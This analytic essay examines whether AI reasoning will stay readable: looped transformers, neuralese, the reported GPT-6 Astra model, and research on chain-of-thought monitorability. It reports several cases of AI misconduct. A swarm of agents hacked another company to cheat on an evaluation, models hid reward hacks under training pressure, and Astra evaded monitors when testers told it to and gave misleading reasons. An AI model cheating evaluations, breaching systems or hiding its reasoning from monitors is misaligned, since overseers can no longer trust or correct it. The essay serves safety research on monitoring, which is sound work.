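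However, the vector model has to be large enough to hold all the parallel results at once, and in the proof, its size can grow with the number of operations. The comparison also counts steps rather than total arithmetic. Xu and Sato defend this by arguing that a looped model uses parallel hardware more fully, so a round takes about as long as writing a token.

Text has the advantage on problems where random guessing helps. One example is counting the ways to set the variables that make a logical formula true, where the formula looks like "(A and B) or (C and not D)" but has many more variables. Counting them exactly is generally intractable, but a program can get a good estimate by trying random settings cleverly. For any error ε and failure probability δ, it can get within a factor of 1 ± ε with probability at least 1 − δ, in a time that grows polynomially with the input length, 1/ε and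 log(1/δ). A text-based model can run such a program because the software picks its tokens at random as it reasons. In Xu and Sato's setup, a vector model makes no random choice until it writes part of its answer. If randomness does help on some problems of this kind, the text-based model can estimate counts that the vector model can't. The same is true of drawing random samples from a large set of solutions.

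So vectors alone are not strictly more powerful than text. But this doesn't refute Arike's argument, which is about a model that can use both. And text's advantage comes from the random choices, not the words, so a vector model that received random numbers as it reasoned could presumably match it.

Xu and Sato also trained small models on four problems with a lot of parallel structure. These are the percentages of correct answers:

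| Problem | Vectors, 8 rounds | Text, 8 steps | Text, 64 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combining a sequence of group elements | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Finding whether a graph connects two points | 99.0 | 81.0 | 100.0 |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.7 | 47.3 | 82.5 |
| Measuring how far apart two strings are | 90.7 | 76.5 | 94.8 |

With eight steps each, the models that reasoned in vectors did far better than the text-based models. When the text-based models could write 64 steps, they matched or beat the vector models on everything except arithmetic. Companies already let models write many thousands of tokens, so the important question is how much computation those tokens take compared with the loops.

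The theorems can't settle that question because, like the earlier proof about written steps, they show only that suitable weights exist, possibly different ones for each input length. The experiments used looped models because these were easier to train than Coconut, the design AI 2027 cites. Each model learned a single, well-defined algorithm, whereas an agent fixing a large program has to combine recall, judgement and calculation, in proportions nobody has measured. The results give companies a reason to try vectors on parallel problems, but not a reason to expect vectors to beat text across an agent's whole job.

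### Would developers pay to keep reasoning readable?

Even if neuralese were somewhat better, companies might keep written reasoning because it helps them oversee their models. OpenAI lists chain-of-thought monitoring as one layer of its safety approach, along with safety training, behavioural tests and code review. People at several leading companies supported Korbak and colleagues' statement, which gives Arike some hope that developers will consider it when they design models. The commenter who is probably Herd argues that readable reasoning is worth a real loss of capability, and puts the chance of outright alignment failure at about 40–60%, rising to 60–80% if companies give up readable reasoning.

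These are good reasons for a company to refuse neuralese, but not strong evidence that it would. Arike thinks companies are unlikely to keep refusing it for long if neuralese models turn out to be much more capable. AI 2027 describes similar incentives. OpenBrain adopts neuralese while racing a Chinese rival, and it generally expects anyone who thinks its safety methods are inadequate to prove it.

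Companies could also agree among themselves not to use neuralese. Unlike a single company's good intentions, an agreement would remove the fear that a competitor will switch first. In a 2026 discussion under the LessWrong post *Features that current AIs don't have that future AIs will have*, one participant called such an agreement entirely reasonable and objected to people treating neuralese as inevitable. Another was pessimistic because Yoshua Bengio had co-authored a paper on recursive reasoning models a year after signing the statement on monitorability. The reply was that senior academics often appear on papers they had little to do with, so his co-authorship is weak evidence of his own views and even weaker evidence of what companies will do.

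### Agents built around a language model

Some of the optimism about text predates today's reasoning models and comes from how people first built agents. In 2023 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini published "Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe", which describes agents that call a language model repeatedly and store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. People can give such an agent a goal by writing it down and find out what it is planning by reading the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that this avoids much of the difficulty of instilling a goal through rewards and then checking whether the agent learned the right one.

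In "Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures" (2023), Seth Herd argued that adding memory and planning to a language model would make it much more capable, so he expected developers to build agents this way for commercial reasons and get readable plans as a side effect. Roger's "The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications" (2023) considered a future in which powerful AIs learn mostly from text and have to do their hard planning in text that people can largely follow.

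Much of this came true. Leading agents are language models in scaffolds, and they write plans and notes. But the argument assumes that the model treats the words in its files roughly as a person would, and companies now train models with RL inside the scaffold, which could break that assumption. If a note leads to a high score, training reinforces writing such notes, whether or not they mean what they appear to mean. The goal in the file might then have little to do with what the agent is pursuing. Kokotajlo and colleagues similarly point out that OpenBrain can write a document setting out how its models should behave and train them on it, but can't check whether they have really adopted it.

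Teams of agents have the same problem. In AI 2027, OpenBrain trains Agent-3 on research challenges that a thousand copies have to solve together, and tells it, "The more impressive it is, the higher your score." That score doesn't reward the copies for sending each other messages that a person could understand. Arike agrees that RL could move models towards alien dialects, but doesn't count this as neuralese. For a supervisor, such dialects could be nearly as bad as neuralese, and so could the artificial languages that the forecasters mention as an alternative to it.

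Models might stop storing their memories in text even if they still reason in it. Another commenter on Arike's post expects agents to need continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights while it works instead of relying on written notes. Those updates would be as hard to read as vectors and would last from one job to the next. Arike is less worried, because a model with limited serial depth would still have to write out any long piece of reasoning, however it had learned the facts. A model that had already learned a plan would be an exception, since it wouldn't need to work one out.

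By 2026, teams of agents could do difficult things without much help from people. In one case mentioned in *What is neuralese?*, OpenAI's models formed a swarm of more than 1,200 agents and hacked into another company, apparently the AI platform Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. The case supports Herd's expectation that agents built around language models would become very capable. It doesn't show that they would beat agents that think in vectors, because there was no such team to compare them with and the essay doesn't describe how the agents communicated. It is also poor evidence that such agents are easy to oversee in practice, since, according to the essay, people at OpenAI were apparently not paying attention to their monitors.

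## What the evidence shows so far

Until September 2026, the public evidence about recurrence came mostly from small research models. Then, on September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Its source, an unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development, said the technique improved the model's performance but meant that Astra and other models like it would reveal less of their thinking.

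*Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post from later that month, collects the reactions. Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, wrote that the news "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". The investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. Larsen, one of the AI 2027 forecasters, noted that neuralese doesn't start until March 2027 in the scenario, so reality seemed to be ahead of it.

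A few hours after the report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's best models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim infers that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning, because GPT-4 couldn't do much in one forward pass. Larsen called the clarification "great news". Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low, but thought companies were still in something of a race to the bottom on monitorability.

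OpenAI released Astra on September 3 without officially confirming that it uses a looped design. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, thinks it very probably does, but points out that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with more ordinary layers. But Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited how far it used the looped design, which is close to a confirmation.

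### What a looped transformer does

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026, is a simple example of recurrent depth. It has 22 layers and uses them twice:

1. The model sends the tokens' vectors up through layers 1 to 22.
2. It sends the resulting vectors back into layer 1 and up through the same 22 layers again.
3. It writes a token.
4. The next token starts at the bottom and also goes through the layers twice.

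Each token therefore goes through 44 layers, although the model stores weights for only 22. This takes about as much computation as an ordinary 44-layer model, but roughly half the memory for the layers' weights. The model can still write a chain of thought of any length, so Kahn's article is wrong to say that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer.

AI 2027's Agent-3 differs from Nanbeige because it feeds vectors from one forward pass into the early layers of the next. If Agent-3 had 44 layers and took 1,000 steps, some of its reasoning could pass through 44,000 layers in a row without becoming a word. In Nanbeige, as in an ordinary transformer, the number of layers that reasoning can pass through this way doesn't grow with the number of steps, so the limit stays at 44. Nanbeige also has nothing like Agent-3's vector memory.

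Researchers have tried designs closer to Agent-3's. Raschka describes the "full-bandwidth transformer" from August 2026, which mixes the final vector from one token into the input for the next. In a model with a billion parameters, this shortened the written reasoning on maths problems without reducing accuracy, but the effect disappeared once the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. The design still writes a token at every step, so the vectors supplement the text instead of replacing it.

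A leading company has very probably adopted a kind of recurrence, about six months earlier than AI 2027 predicted. But nothing in the reports about Astra suggests that it passes vectors from token to token or keeps them as memory, the parts of neuralese that would let an agent stop thinking in English.

### How far looping can go

Greenblatt wasn't fully reassured by Pachocki's reply, because it would also be true of a model whose depth OpenAI had set low and could easily increase. An ordinary model's depth is fixed in training, but a company could train a looped model with a few loops to save compute and then run it with more, perhaps after a little extra training.

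Arike, in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026), guesses that Astra loops three or four times. Published models vary a lot:

| Model | Year | Parameters | Loops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huginn | 2025 | 3.5 billion | 32 on average in training, up to 64 in use |
| Ouro | 2025 | up to 2.6 billion | 4 |
| Nanbeige4.2 | 2026 | 3 billion | 2 |
| Loopie | 2026 | 20 billion | 2 |

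The larger and newer models loop less. Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop helped only slightly, slowed training and made it less stable. Huginn mostly stopped improving on a test of common sense after about eight loops, but kept improving for longer on maths and coding. As Arike says, this makes a race to hundreds of loops look less likely, but nobody has published a test near Astra's size. Arike also relied on an AI model to summarise most of this literature.

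Comparing models by loop count can be misleading, because they loop different numbers of layers. Huginn repeats only four of its eight layers, so 64 loops take a token through 4 × 64 + 4 = 260 layers. Ouro's larger version repeats all 48 of its layers, so four loops take a token through 192.

Fabien Roger's limit for reasoning in text, which the previous section mentioned, counts serial operations instead. Roger puts one forward pass of GPT-3 at about 400 of them, which gives:

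100,000 ÷ 400 = 250 loops

A model as deep as GPT-3 could therefore go through all its layers 250 times before each token and still count as reasoning in text. If GPT-4's forward pass is about as long as GPT-3's, Astra's forward pass takes at most about 800 operations, less than 1% of the limit. Astra would also be well within the stricter limit of 10,000 that Arike proposed in 2025.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks limits like these are far too loose. Experts Irving had been asking about circuit complexity, the theory of what logic circuits of a given size and depth can compute, had so far agreed that a limit on depth is informative only if it is very low. If a model can go through hundreds of layers between tokens, Irving considers the limit "a fake bound". On this view, we need to know how much a model can work out between tokens, not just that it writes one every so often.

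Arike finds this plausible, and experiments that Arike worked on show why. The experiments measured how long a problem, in human working time, a model can solve without writing anything down. They suggested that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double that length. Since 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2, a model with slightly more than twice the layers could solve problems about eight times as long. Arike isn't very confident in the 1.3, and expects extra loops to help less than extra layers. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a model could stay "within a factor of two" and still do much more silently. Pachocki also compared Astra with GPT-4, not with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so outsiders can't tell how much deeper Astra is than Sol.

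### Text that reveals less

AI 2027 and its critics mostly argued about whether agents would keep writing their reasoning down. Astra writes its reasoning down, but its chain of thought is less useful to a monitor than Sol's, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

OpenAI measured this with tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by its researchers. Astra does a task, and a second model, the monitor, reads its chain of thought and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint changed Astra's answer or whether Astra cheated on a coding problem. The score is the share of cases where the behavior occurred that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. If it catches 80% and clears 90%, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

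Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought, but it didn't always close. In one test, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but its chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion. Astra disclosed the influence more openly in its final answers than Sol did, and monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra overall.

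Astra can also do much more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, in a single forward pass, Astra can solve half of the competition maths problems that take people 30.9 minutes. For Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. The institute could generally understand Astra's written reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases. It also found some early evidence that the reasoning gets less readable later in long tasks.

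Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models exam questions with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to alternate capital and small letters. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. When testers told Astra to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide long reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

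As recently as March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", and it found in research that month that RL made models worse at controlling their chains of thought. But Astra's control increased during RL.

### What is making the text less useful

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture didn't cause the increase in control, and fairly confident that the company put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. Korbak, then still at OpenAI, attributed the whole drop in monitorability to "a jump in intelligence". AI 2027's worry about architecture would look well founded if looping caused these changes.

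*Astra is hard to monitor* questions that explanation. The post argues that Astra's general ability would predict a result of five to nine minutes on the silent maths problems, not 30, so something else must have changed. It adds that OpenAI's explanation would be worse news if true, because every more capable model would be harder to monitor.

OpenAI looked at the causes more systematically in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 10, 2026). It studied how pretraining, architecture, RL and model-generated training data affect what a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control one. Better pretraining and some architectural changes increased what models could do without a chain of thought. RL and model-generated data could make them better at controlling what they wrote in one. Neither ability directly measures monitorability,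 but OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they get more intelligent.

This makes the September claims look a bit too broad. Architecture can affect how much a model needs to write, even though it may not have given Astra more control over its text. It is still unclear how much of Astra's gain came from looping.

The result on pretraining complicates both sides' arguments. The study measured pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better and which every company tries to reduce. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by the LessWrong user draganover (2026), collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with more silent ability. So models that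 reason in text could stay competitive, as the critics of AI 2027 expect, while ordinary progress makes their text less informative.

The best direct test of looping so far comes from *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026), which used Ouro, a model that lets researchers change the number of loops. The researchers gave Ouro problems along with a user's correct guess at the answer, and told it not to mention the guess. Another model then checked whether the chain of thought disclosed relying on the guess. When the researchers increased the loops from four to eight, the smaller Ouro model's monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The score did not clearly fall on five other kinds of task.

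Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no systematic difference. This suggests that a model's depth matters more than whether it comes from looping. But the Ouro models are much smaller than Astra, and the ordinary models were trained differently, which makes the comparison with them fairly noisy.

Training can damage readable reasoning without any change in architecture. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's account of a small experimental run in which training put pressure on the chain of thought. The share of reward hacks (ways of getting a high score by cheating) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run without the pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

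OpenAI had also accidentally graded chains of thought while training some models before Astra. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. A reviewer at Redwood Research said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. A small amount of pressure may do little harm, but Google's result is a good reason to avoid it.

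Some evidence suggests that the text can also become unreadable on its own. A commenter on Arike's 2026 post cited the 2025 paper "Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought" in reply to the suggestion that this would require continual learning. Astra's problems so far are mostly missing reasoning and some odd phrases, rather than a private language.

Companies may be able to reverse some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The method doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't directly teach the model to fool one. It improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. It is not yet known whether the method would work on a model like Astra.

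### Whether developers will hold a limit

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper on monitorability. In it, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, evaluate it, and report the results. Under the EU's code of practice, companies file those results with the EU's AI Office. The paper also cited the research on recurrent depth that Astra's technique reportedly resembles.

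OpenAI has done a fair amount of what the paper asked. It published long and unflattering test results for Astra, and it reportedly limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning readable. But it also released Astra knowing that it was harder to monitor, on the grounds that it was better aligned than Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of the evidence for that alignment comes from reading Astra's chain of thought.

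Korbak, Kokotajlo and Pachocki, who co-wrote the paper, still say they want a limit on unmonitorable models. Korbak wrote that the day a leading lab trains a large recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model would be "one of the darkest in the current AI era", but that it had not come yet. He wanted companies to commit jointly to preventing it. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to help set up an industry standard with proper technical specifications. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki admitted that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought was "progressively diminishing", and called for mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

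OpenAI's actual promise is weaker. The company says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations, but it hasn't said what the limit is. It also says that other methods, such as monitoring a model's internal activity, could replace reading its written reasoning. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise and still give up readable reasoning, which might be reasonable if those methods work.

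Developers may have given up little so far by limiting how many times their models loop. Kahn writes that looped models can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. But a more careful comparison that Raschka describes, which matched looped and ordinary models on computation per token, number of parameters and memory for earlier tokens, estimated that looping saves only about 7% to 18% of training compute. If the gains from further loops are also small, companies have little reason to add them. We don't yet know whether OpenAI would keep to a low depth if a deeper model were much better.
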